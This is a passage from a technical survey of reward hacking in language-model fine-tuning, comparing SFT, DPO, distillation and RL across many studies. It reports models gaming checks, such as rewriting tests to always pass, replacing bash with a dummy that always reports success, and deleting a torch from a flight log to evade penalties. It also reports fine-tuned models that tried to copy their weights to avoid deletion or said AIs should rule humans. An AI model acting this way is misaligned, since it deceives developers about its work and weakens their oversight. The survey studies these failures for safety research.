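The extra term matters most when $z$ is large. Suppose a rare answer's reward is 1 higher than every other answer's, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimum behind DPO can make this answer about 22,000 times as likely as before, whereas the optimum behind χPO makes it only about 9 times as likely. If the high reward is a mistake, the model will produce the answer far less often under χPO than under DPO.

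With this change, both answers in a pair can still become less likely. In the worked example, where the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected one's by 10, χPO's loss is 0.367, almost the same as DPO's 0.371. But the change limits where the freed probability can go, because an unseen answer can gain a very large share only if its implicit reward becomes enormous. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, χPO can do about as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other answers badly. The comparable bounds for DPO depend on how well the data cover every policy the model could become. Huang and colleagues also construct a case where adding the SFT loss to DPO does not give the same protection.

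Their experiment used the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives the win rate after one, two and four passes through the data.

| $\beta$ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.8% → 50.3% → 38.0% | 56.5% → 56.1% → 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 14.7% → 3.4% → 0.5% | 50.6% → 52.8% → 51.6% |

With the standard setting, $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the two methods did about equally well. χPO did better only when training was longer or the penalty weaker, so it mainly protects against badly chosen settings. Even χPO lost eight points between the second and fourth passes at the higher $\beta$. The test covers one small model and one task, and χPO does not correct wrong labels on answers that the data cover well.

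Keeping a model close to its reference model during preference training may not prevent reward hacking in later RL. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its reference. They then ran RL against a group of small reward models, with accuracy on school maths problems as the true objective. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking was 31.1 at the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest. They conclude that a model kept closer to its reference during DPO hacks more in later RL.

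The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. A higher $\beta$ in the DPO stage also meant a stronger penalty in the RL stage, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that cautious training makes a model's outputs less varied and so easier to push toward ones the reward models score wrongly, but all three models' outputs were almost equally varied before RL. Whether cautious preference training helps or harms later RL remains open.

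### Overfitting, missing data and bad labels

A rise and fall in quality can result from a model exploiting a proxy or from ordinary overfitting, in which it learns accidental details of its training examples. Huang and colleagues distinguish a third problem, in which the training data do not cover the answers the model has started to give. A developer can tell the three apart by testing the model on new preference pairs and having the original raters, or the model that supplied the labels, judge its latest answers.

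| Cause of the decline | Ranking of new pairs like those in the data | Original raters' view of the model's latest answers | Independent check of quality | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse | Fewer passes or more pairs |
| Missing data | May stay good | Gets worse | Gets worse | Labels on the model's current answers |
| Bad labels | Stays good | Improves | Gets worse | Better labels |

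Only bad labels produce reward hacking in the usual sense, because the people or programs that supply the proxy rate the worse answers higher only when the labels are bad. If the implicit reward counts as the proxy, missing data can produce it too, since the model may give a high implicit reward to answers that no rater would have chosen.

The decline in quality seems to have different causes in different experiments. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, before the model had seen any pair twice, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. In Tang and colleagues' offline runs, the same model supplied the labels and judged the results, which rules out bad labels. The offline models also ranked only 60 to 70% of their training pairs correctly, so they had memorized little. That leaves missing data as the most likely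 cause. Huang and colleagues' results fit a mixture of causes, because DPO got worse with every extra pass but also collapsed within a single pass when $\beta$ was very small.

Williams and colleagues' results clearly come from bad labels. The model wrote new conversations in every round and the simulated users rated them more and more highly, so neither memorization nor missing data can explain the harm. Growing length probably has two causes, since raters somewhat prefer longer answers and the model extends that preference to lengths they never judged. Showing the original raters a sample of the latest, longest answers would show which cause matters more. If the raters like them, the labels are at fault, and more labels from the same people will make the problem worse.

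## How a model learns to hack from examples alone

A model can learn to hack from SFT on texts it didn't write, even though nothing scores its own outputs. Some of these texts contain hacks, for example because the teacher model that wrote them cheated. Others reach an honest answer but include reasoning about how to cheat, and others only describe AI systems that cheat. A teacher also reflects the developers' goals only imperfectly, so a student that learns to imitate it more closely can end up further from those goals.

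### Demonstrations of hacks

For *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks. In each one, a user asks for a piece of work and explains how they will evaluate it. They might run a few unit tests on a simple function, look for polite phrases in an email, or check that a summary is readable by looking for short sentences. The reply does well on that measure but is poor work. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and a judge based on the same model removed any with harmful or dishonest replies.

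The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen3 models on these dialogues. The models then exploited measures they had not seen in training. They also tended to choose graders who were likely to overlook bad work, and when asked to write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that always gave the maximum. In a chess environment where a model can win by tampering with the game's files, the fine-tuned model tried to cheat 94% of the time, even when the prompt did not suggest it. But fine-tuning lowered its success rate from 27% to 8% when the prompt told it to hack, probably because training on single replies made it worse at tasks with many steps. A control model trained on ordinary dialogues had a similar problem.

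Every user in the dataset states the measure, so a model could learn that the measure is what the user wants. That would be closer to following instructions too literally than to cheating. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* (2025) describes an experiment that weakens this interpretation, because its prompts say that the hack is unethical and forbidden. In one task, a drone inspects a burnt warehouse and earns a point for each hot spot it photographs. The model can earn more points by lighting new fires with the drone's welding torch and then deleting the torch from the flight log, which is the only thing the penalty system checks.

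Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on hacks that caused only minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking required serious harm. Fine-tuning on tasks without oversight raised hacking from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to evade oversight. These results are good evidence that hacking spreads to more harmful actions. They are weaker evidence that it spreads to different kinds of work, because a language model wrote all 8,993 tasks to the same plan and every prompt explains how the reward works.

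After training on *School of Reward Hacks*, GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scores. It sometimes said that AIs should rule over humans, or tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion. Training on the coding examples alone did not produce this behaviour, which required a wide variety of hacks in the training data. The broader misbehaviour seems less consistent than the hacking. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions a 2026 project that trained open models with RL on hackable coding problems and got consistent hacking, but only inconsistent misbehaviour elsewhere.

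### A few hacks that passed the filter

Developers are more likely to train a model on hacks by accident than on purpose. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a developer tries to collect honest solutions from a teacher model but includes a few hacks.

The task is the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the player combines numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with the test. It returns edited versions of both, so it can pass by filling in a correct answer, changing the numbers or the target, or rewriting the test to always pass. The proxy is whether the returned test passes. The true objective is a correct answer to the original problem. A program can check this exactly, but training never uses that check.

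OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it occasionally cheated, for example by rewriting the test. These hacks stayed in the data because they passed, and they made up about 1.2% of it, or roughly 190 examples.

The researchers first ran RL, without any SFT, on eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They rewarded the models for passing the test and added a basic reward for the right format. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game. They then fine-tuned those six on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the RL.

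After SFT alone, the six models hardly ever hacked. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a hacking rate of 96.3% when it always chose its most likely next token, and 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. Qwen3-8B also hacked most of the time. As these two models hacked more, they solved fewer problems honestly. The hacking rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why some models hacked less, but they did not test this.

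A control run shows that the few hacks in the SFT data caused the hacking during RL. The researchers removed all of those hacks, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining data and ran the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems without hacking, more than under any other treatment they tried.

A small change in the starting rate can matter this much because RL can only reward hacks that the model produces. Each step of these runs used 32 problems with eight outputs each, and a whole run produced at most 160,000 outputs. If a model rewrites the test once in a million outputs, it will probably never do so during the run. If SFT raises the rate to one in a thousand, the model rewrites the test about once every four steps and earns the full reward each time. At that rate, a developer who reads 100 outputs after SFT still has a 90% chance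 of seeing no hacks.

### How many hacks it takes

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the more resistant models had simply seen too few hacks. They made smaller SFT datasets of 2,000 examples each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, then fine-tuned three small models on each dataset and ran RL. The table gives the approximate hacking rate at which each model levelled off.

| Model | 5% hacks in the SFT data | 10% or 20% hacks in the SFT data |
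|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

A larger share of hacks in the training examples made the models start hacking earlier and made the two Qwen models hack more. The share also seems to matter more than the number. When hacks made up 5% of the examples, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on only 100 of them, about half as many as in the full dataset, yet it hacked far more after RL. But the smaller dataset also had far fewer honest solutions, which may have left the model with more problems that it could pass only by cheating.

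Honest examples in the SFT data may even have made one model less likely to hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after RL without SFT, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model levelled off at about 19% when RL followed SFT on data with 5% hacks. If the two runs are comparable, the honest examples that made up the other 95% of the data reduced hacking more than the hacks increased it.

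### What kind of hack the model learns

The two models that Khalifa and colleagues examined in detail cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had gone through SFT, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had only gone through RL, never did so and instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

Both models received a problem with the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. The smaller model tried a few sums, reached 175 and changed the target to match. The larger one gave up, left the answer empty and replaced the test with a function that always returns "True". The problem can be solved without cheating, since 83 − 10 − 96/6 = 57.

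Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the SFT data taught a specific way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. This is plausible because rewriting the test was one of o4-mini's own tricks. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT.

The hacking also spread to tasks where it took another form. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. When they hacked, the models mostly copied the expected outputs of the visible tests into their programs instead of rewriting the tests. GPT-5 nano judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, and its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers. After SFT and RL on Countdown, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41%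 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with the original models. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after SFT and reached 17% only after RL. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, the rates after RL were only 10 to 14%.

### Honest answers with reasoning about cheating

A developer who removes every hack from the training data may still leave in the reasoning that leads to hacks. In 2025, researchers tested this with GPT-4o mini on simple coding problems. Each prompt included some tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only if it contained a special case for the wrong one. The experiment had three steps:

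1. The researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this instruction, GPT-4o mini hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones and had a language model screen the result for remaining hacks. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the screening had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
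3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these solutions with the instruction deleted from the prompts.

On new problems of the same kind, GPT-4o mini then hacked more often than before, although every program in its training data was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell. (Other researchers use a similar mismatch between prompts in the opposite direction, to reduce hacking.)

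The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each program. Half of the training examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy this test, but wrote the correct function. When the prompt doesn't include the instruction, training on such an example teaches the model to think about special cases without being told to.

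The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often before this training. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

The same training data could make one model hack more and another hack less. Suppose that 30% of the examples contain thoughts of cheating, and that a model trained on them has such thoughts 30% of the time. Suppose also that, because all the examples end honestly, it learns to act on these thoughts only one time in five. It then hacks in 6% of its outputs. A model that thought about cheating 5% of the time before training, and acted on it half the time, would go from hacking in 2.5% of its outputs to 6%. One that thought about it 60% of the time, and also acted on it half the time, would drop from 30% to 6%.

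Some readers found the result unsurprising, since training a model on outputs produced with an instruction, but leaving the instruction out of the training data, is a known way to make the model behave as if the instruction were always present. The researchers had expected some push towards hacking, but not that it would outweigh 146 honest endings. Another reader suspected that the filter had mostly kept problems that were hard to hack, where the model could get no closer to cheating than mentioning a hack. Sampling ten solutions to each problem reduces this bias but does not remove it.

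A third objection was to the researchers' remark that the honest examples caused nearly as much hacking as training on hacks alone. The model trained on hacks had seen the instruction during training, so it could have learned to hack only when told to. The most useful missing test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole explanation. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable, and they also doubted that this mechanism explains why today's leading models hack.

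### Documents about hacking

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models at Anthropic on texts that contained no tasks or solutions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude always hacks its reward when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. They used the usual next-word loss on models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

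The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review from a phone's specifications. The examples in the prompt showed only good behaviour.

| Model | Hacking before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

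The changes are modest, and the second-largest model in the series showed no increase. The criteria for a hack were also loose, since an honest review may use too many superlatives. Rewriting the test function in a coding task is a clearer case. Haiku attempted this in 0.09% of cases after training on the documents about hacking and a short RL stage that rewarded only answer format, compared with 0.02% for the model given no documents.

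More realistic training afterwards, either SFT on conversations or RL for helpful and harmless behaviour, brought test rewriting back to zero or close to it, though slight increases in milder kinds of hacking sometimes remained. The documents may also have had an effect that appeared only under RL. In another experiment, models were trained with SFT that left very little sign of reward-seeking, then with RL that rewarded hacks. All of them hacked more, but those trained on documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about maximizing reward much more often than the others. *Countdown-Code* also found that models that looked alike after SFT behaved differently after RL.

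The training used 92 to 150 million tokens of text on a single theme, right at the end of the original training. Ordinary web text about reward hacking is mixed in with far more text on other subjects, so its effect is probably much smaller.

### Number sequences from a hacking teacher

A model can even pick up a tendency to hack from data that looks unrelated to hacking to a reader. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs on an unrelated subject. They made a copy of Qwen3.6-27B cheat at chess by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. This teacher won 90.6% of its games against a chess engine that it could beat only by cheating. They then had the teacher continue 100,000 sequences of numbers and trained students on the continuations.

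The cheating teacher's students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from a normal teacher, or from teachers altered with random vectors, cheated in at most 7.3%. Each student was tested on only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher reached at least 50%.

The method was stronger than ordinary SFT because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, rather than only the token it chose. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues passed on a habit of answering in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Training on the chosen tokens alone also worked, but it needed 50 times as much data and had a weaker effect. The student and the teacher also came from the same base model. When the researchers tried to teach a model from a different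 family to count letters this way, the skill did not transfer. The greatest risk is therefore to developers who train a model on the outputs of closely related models, and reading or filtering the text would not reveal the problem.

### Teachers as imperfect stand-ins

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Even a teacher that never cheats only approximates what the developers want. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as a pattern during training in which the student's outputs get closer to the teacher's but further from the target the teacher was supposed to represent. The distance to the teacher is the proxy, and the distance to the target measures the true objective.

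Nobody can measure how far a model's answers are from an ideal set of human answers, so the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter model, the "oracle", as the target. They fine-tuned a teacher and a smaller student on a limited number of the oracle's answers. The student then learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities on a much larger set of prompts. The tasks were summarization, translation and instruction following.

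In the main experiment, on summarization, the teacher answered each of 200,000 prompts once, and the student made 50 passes over these answers. The student kept getting closer to the teacher, even on new prompts, but eventually began to move away from the oracle. This did not happen when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every pass, or when the student made only one to three passes over the fixed answers. The problem was worse when the same total number of answers came from fewer prompts, and milder when every prompt had more answers.

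Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which a student would stop improving on new prompts even by the teacher's standard. But the two are closely related here, because teacher hacking appeared only when the student reused the same answers many times. Students with fresh answers ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle, so the teacher's faults alone did not make close imitation harmful.

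Developers can watch for teacher hacking without an oracle by plotting the student's distance to the teacher against training time on logarithmic scales. In the experiments, this distance fell along a straight line when the student trained on fresh data, but with fixed data it left the line at about the time teacher hacking began.

### When the teacher grades the student's own text

Fresh data does not always prevent the student from exploiting its teacher. In on-policy distillation, which several developers of leading models now use, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every token. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, point out that this amounts to RL with the teacher as a reward model. Let $h$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. A common version of the method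 minimizes the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, and

$$-D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid h)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\log \pi_T(a \mid h)\big] + \mathcal{H}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

The first term on the right is an average reward, which is high when the teacher assigns high probability to the student's tokens. The second is the entropy, which is larger when the student spreads its probability over more tokens.

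With one pair of models, this raised the student's accuracy on competition maths from 20.9% to 37.1%. With another, in which Qwen3-4B taught the untuned base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the student's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%. Its answers grew longer until 99.4% of them hit the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

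When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's score, the long and repetitive ones scored highest, so the fault was visible before training began. A plausible reason is that once a text has repeated a sentence several times, another repetition is easy to predict, so even a teacher that would never start such a loop assigns a high probability to continuing it.

Excluding from training any answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy across four sets of maths problems from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already gone through SFT avoided the collapse and gave an accuracy of 16.4%. This may explain why Tiapkin and colleagues saw no such problem when their students wrote the text, since those students had gone through SFT first. A teacher can thus write good answers and still be a poor judge of a student's bad ones. Its ability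 to judge them matters only when the training includes text the student wrote.

### Whether hacking requires optimization of a proxy

Plain SFT has no proxy score to exploit, but a model can still learn to cheat on tasks from it. Hu and colleagues trained models on documents that contained no examples of hacks, without selecting anything for its score at any step, and this made the models cheat slightly more often.

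Optimizing a proxy still strongly affected how often models cheated. When only a small share of the SFT examples were hacks, as in *Countdown-Code*, hacking was barely detectable until RL began. Ordinary SFT produced high rates of hacking mainly when the researchers had filled the data with hacks. But optimizing a faulty proxy was not sufficient on its own. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked at all when it was first fine-tuned on clean data and then went through the same RL with the same loophole.

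o4-mini may have learned the hacks in the *Countdown-Code* data through RL, which OpenAI had used to train it, but the experiment cannot confirm this. If such hacks get into the SFT data, the student model may pass every inspection and start cheating only when someone else trains it further with RL.

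## What reinforcement learning adds: exploration, penalties and repeated feedback

The few hacks in the *Countdown-Code* data had almost no visible effect until RL began, so RL must do something that ordinary SFT does not. It trains on new outputs from the model as the model changes, makes failed outputs less likely, updates the model many times using the same score, and can reward a long sequence of actions for its final result. Some supervised methods share one of these features, and others gain them when developers repeat the training loop.

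### Finding hacks that no dataset contains

SFT trains a model to copy what is in its dataset, whereas RL can reinforce anything the model tries. *Steering RL Training*, a project on preventing reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt named the function that would test the solution but did not mention that the model's own code could replace that function. Before training, the model tried to replace it in 0.09% of its outputs. In every run, the model began hacking regularly after 80 to 100 steps of RL, and the final models hacked on about 79% of test problems.

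RL reinforced the hack even from that low starting rate, as it did with the rare hacks in *Countdown-Code*. The model wrote several kinds of replacement function. Some did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and some contained wrong expected answers that matched its own program's output. It also used the hack on test problems where the function had a different name.

RL can also improve a hack that does not work at first. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, edit the tests for LeetCode problems, but did not suggest that they do so. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still failed, because the new tests included checks that their own programs could not pass. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, using print statements that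 could never fail. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. A developer who sampled only from the starting models and kept the passing outputs would have discarded most of the early rewrites.

SFT on a fixed dataset lacks this kind of exploration, as do a single round of rejection sampling and DPO on fixed pairs. Expert iteration has it because each round samples from a new model. Preference training that collects new pairs also has it. Both explore more slowly than RL because they take new samples once per round rather than every few updates.

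Models trained with RL do not always find the hacks, however. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. The group tried many versions of RL on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

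EleutherAI then used SFT to fine-tune other models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models are slow to extend hacking from one problem to another, which could also explain the RL results.

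But Qwen3-4B learned to hack in every run of *Steering RL Training*, so the model family cannot be the whole explanation. There, the same trick worked on every problem, and the prompt included the name of the function to replace. With 26 exploits, a trick that works on one problem often fails on the next, so each trick earns less reward. EleutherAI's results do not show whether SFT or RL causes more hacking, because no model went through both. The SFT examples also demonstrated exploits, while the models trained with RL had to find them.

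### Pushing down failed outputs

RL lowers the probability of outputs that score below average, which may include honest attempts when a check has a loophole. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for a hard problem, and the only one that passes does so by rewriting the test. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The hack gets a weight of about +3.9, and each of the 15 honest failures gets about −0.26. The update makes the hack more likely and all the honest attempts less likely.

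Penalizing failures does not change the average direction of the first training step, but it can matter when the sample is small and later in training. It can also temporarily reduce hacking, because it discourages failed hacks as well as failed solutions. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models' first attempts to rewrite the tests failed, and the models largely stopped trying. Rewrites became common again only in a form that worked.

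Reinforcement learning can also discourage hacks if the developer can recognize them. *Steering RL Training* compared penalizing hacks with leaving them out of the update, using a perfect detector in both cases. The hacking rate stayed at about zero with the penalty but rose to 0.9% when hacks were left out. In the second case, the model continued to overwrite the test function while also giving correct solutions, and training still rewarded those outputs.

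SFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning have no explicit penalty for bad outputs, even when repeated. DPO and KTO train the model to make bad examples less likely, but with a fixed dataset they can penalize only the mistakes it contains, which may not be the ones the current model makes. Collecting new examples from the current model fixes this.

### Many updates against the same score

A small bias in each update can become large over hundreds of updates. Gao and colleagues' RL runs without a penalty kept moving away from the reference model for as long as training continued. In *Steering RL Training*, stopping after 50 steps would have ended the run before hacking took hold.

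How soon a model starts reward hacking depends partly on how often honest work earns a reward. When Wu and Tang replaced the hard problems with easier ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. In another test, they capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, with caps ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models began hacking successfully.

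One round of SFT or DPO lacks this repeated feedback because the outputs it learns from stay the same, even if it passes over them many times. Expert iteration adds the feedback with each new round, and a few rounds may be enough for a rare hack to become common. Suppose a hack appears in 0.09% of outputs and always gets the highest score, and SFT copies the best of 16 outputs perfectly. The hack's share rises to 1.4% after one round, 21% after two and 97% after three.

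Each round of expert iteration can change the model much more than a single RL step does, so having fewer rounds than RL has steps does not by itself make expert iteration safe. In practice, hacking usually grows more slowly than in this example, because SFT copies the selected outputs imperfectly and a pass/fail check does not rank hacks above honest solutions.

### Rewarding long sequences of actions

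An agent that works on a computer may take dozens of actions before a check scores the result. RL can credit every action for that result, including early ones that received no reward on their own. It can therefore teach a hack with several parts, as it did for some of the models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

That project trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on varied coding tasks. Asked to write a compression program, the models sometimes produced one that saved the uncompressed data to a file and returned a short string, with a matching decompressor that read the data back from the file. In one attempt, Kimi K2.5 took several steps to get at the contents of the test files. The researchers had tried to build tasks that no single hack could solve, but GPT-OSS 120B replaced bash, the program that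 ran the test commands, with a dummy that always reported success.

In new environments, however, the trained models often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with, even when looking through the files would have revealed a better one. The researchers suggest that a small length penalty during training may have contributed to this.

SFT on single replies gives a model no practice at long sequences of actions, and Taylor and colleagues' models became worse at carrying out a chess hack with many steps. SFT on recordings of whole tasks can teach long sequences, and repeated rounds can teach the model sequences it found itself. *CUA-Master* uses repeated rounds, although a filter based only on the final result will also keep recordings in which an early step disabled the check. Preference losses can also compare whole recordings.

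Developers can instead score every step with a process reward model. This gives more precise feedback but creates new opportunities for hacking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two process reward models for maths that shared a base model and were trained on the same solutions. One learned through SFT from labels marking the first wrong step. The other learned through RL, without correctness labels, to match a language model's judgements of where the first error was.

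The researchers then used each grader to train other models with RL. With the SFT-trained grader, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at about step 30 and began to write empty or very short answers, which the grader scored highly. With the RL-trained grader, it collapsed at about step 100 and wrote one sensible step of the solution before stopping. The training method scored each solution roughly by its lowest-scoring step, so a shorter answer had fewer steps that could lower its score.

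The two graders differed in both their labels and how they learned, so Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third with SFT, like the first, but on labels the second had produced. The model trained against this third grader no longer wrote empty answers, and instead put a whole solution into one long step. They conclude that the type of hack depends mainly on the labels.

This experiment varied how the grader was trained, but the policy always learned through RL, so it cannot show whether a policy hacks more after SFT or after RL. The third grader was also tested with only one policy model. The hacks were unfinished solutions with the second grader and complete ones with the third, so the way a grader learns may still have some effect.

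### Why online training can beat offline training

Many developers use RL because it often produces better models from the same preference data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Offline training, such as DPO, fits the model directly to the preferences. Online training first fits a reward model to the preferences, then uses it to score new answers from the model as it trains. These scores add no information about what people want, because the reward model learned from the same preferences.

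The two approaches have the same ideal solution under certain conditions. Every policy corresponds to a reward model, as in the derivation of DPO. If every possible reward model also corresponds to a possible policy, and optimization is perfect, the reward model that best fits the preferences leads to the policy that best fits them.

Experiments gave a different result. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR, the dataset of summaries that Rafailov and colleagues had used, and applied the DPO loss in both cases. For online training, a model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's highest and lowest choices became a new pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

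| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on the fixed pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then two passes of DPO on the fixed pairs | 52.2% | – |
| SFT, then DPO on new pairs | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, DPO on the fixed pairs, then DPO on new pairs | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training on new pairs from the SFT model took the same number of steps as one pass over the fixed pairs, so longer training does not explain the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new pairs barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that more samples make optimization easier.

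Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A neural network can learn a simple rule for judging from fewer examples, and online training then looks for a policy that does well by that rule. In offline training, the model has to directly learn the more complicated skill of writing. Their finding that a small reward model chose summaries about as well as a much larger one supports this explanation.

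The paper also tested this explanation by removing the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. With summaries of only two words, online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than before. Another test scored summaries by their overlap with a human summary that the model could not see. Predicting that score well would require knowing the human summary, and a model that knew it could easily write a good one. Online training brought no improvement in this test. The paper predicts a wider gap on long tasks with many steps, but does not test this.

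If the explanation is right, it also suggests how online training could increase hacking. A reward model may learn a simple rule that is partly wrong, such as preferring longer summaries, and online training will then favour answers that satisfy this rule far beyond the labelled pairs. Swamy and colleagues did not measure hacking or compare the models at equal KL divergence, so their experiments do not show that this happened. Online training also did better on a measure that did not use GPT-4o and was based on the original preferences and distance from the reference model.

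The experiments also provide less evidence about RL than the paper's subtitle, *The Value of Reinforcement Learning in Fine-Tuning*, suggests. The online models in the table were trained with one round of DPO on newly scored answers. Repeating the training loop once with a supervised preference loss can therefore bring much of the benefit, and presumably some of the risk.

### Staying close to the reference model

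One result seems to favour RL on safety. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget when they learn a new task through SFT or RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and a separate model on a simulated robot task. They used the same prompts for both methods, tried dozens of settings, and gave RL no KL penalty. At equal skill on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities.

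A model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, largely predicted how much it forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. RL reached the same skill with less divergence because it learned from outputs the model already tended to produce, while SFT could pull the model towards answers written very differently from its own.

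Shenfeld and colleagues then separated two of RL's features by training on the science questions in four ways.

| Method | Samples from the current model? | Pushes wrong answers down? | Distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Small |
| RL with reward 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones | Yes | No | Small |
| SFT on outside answers | No | No | Large |
| SimPO, a preference loss, on outside answers | No | Yes | Large |

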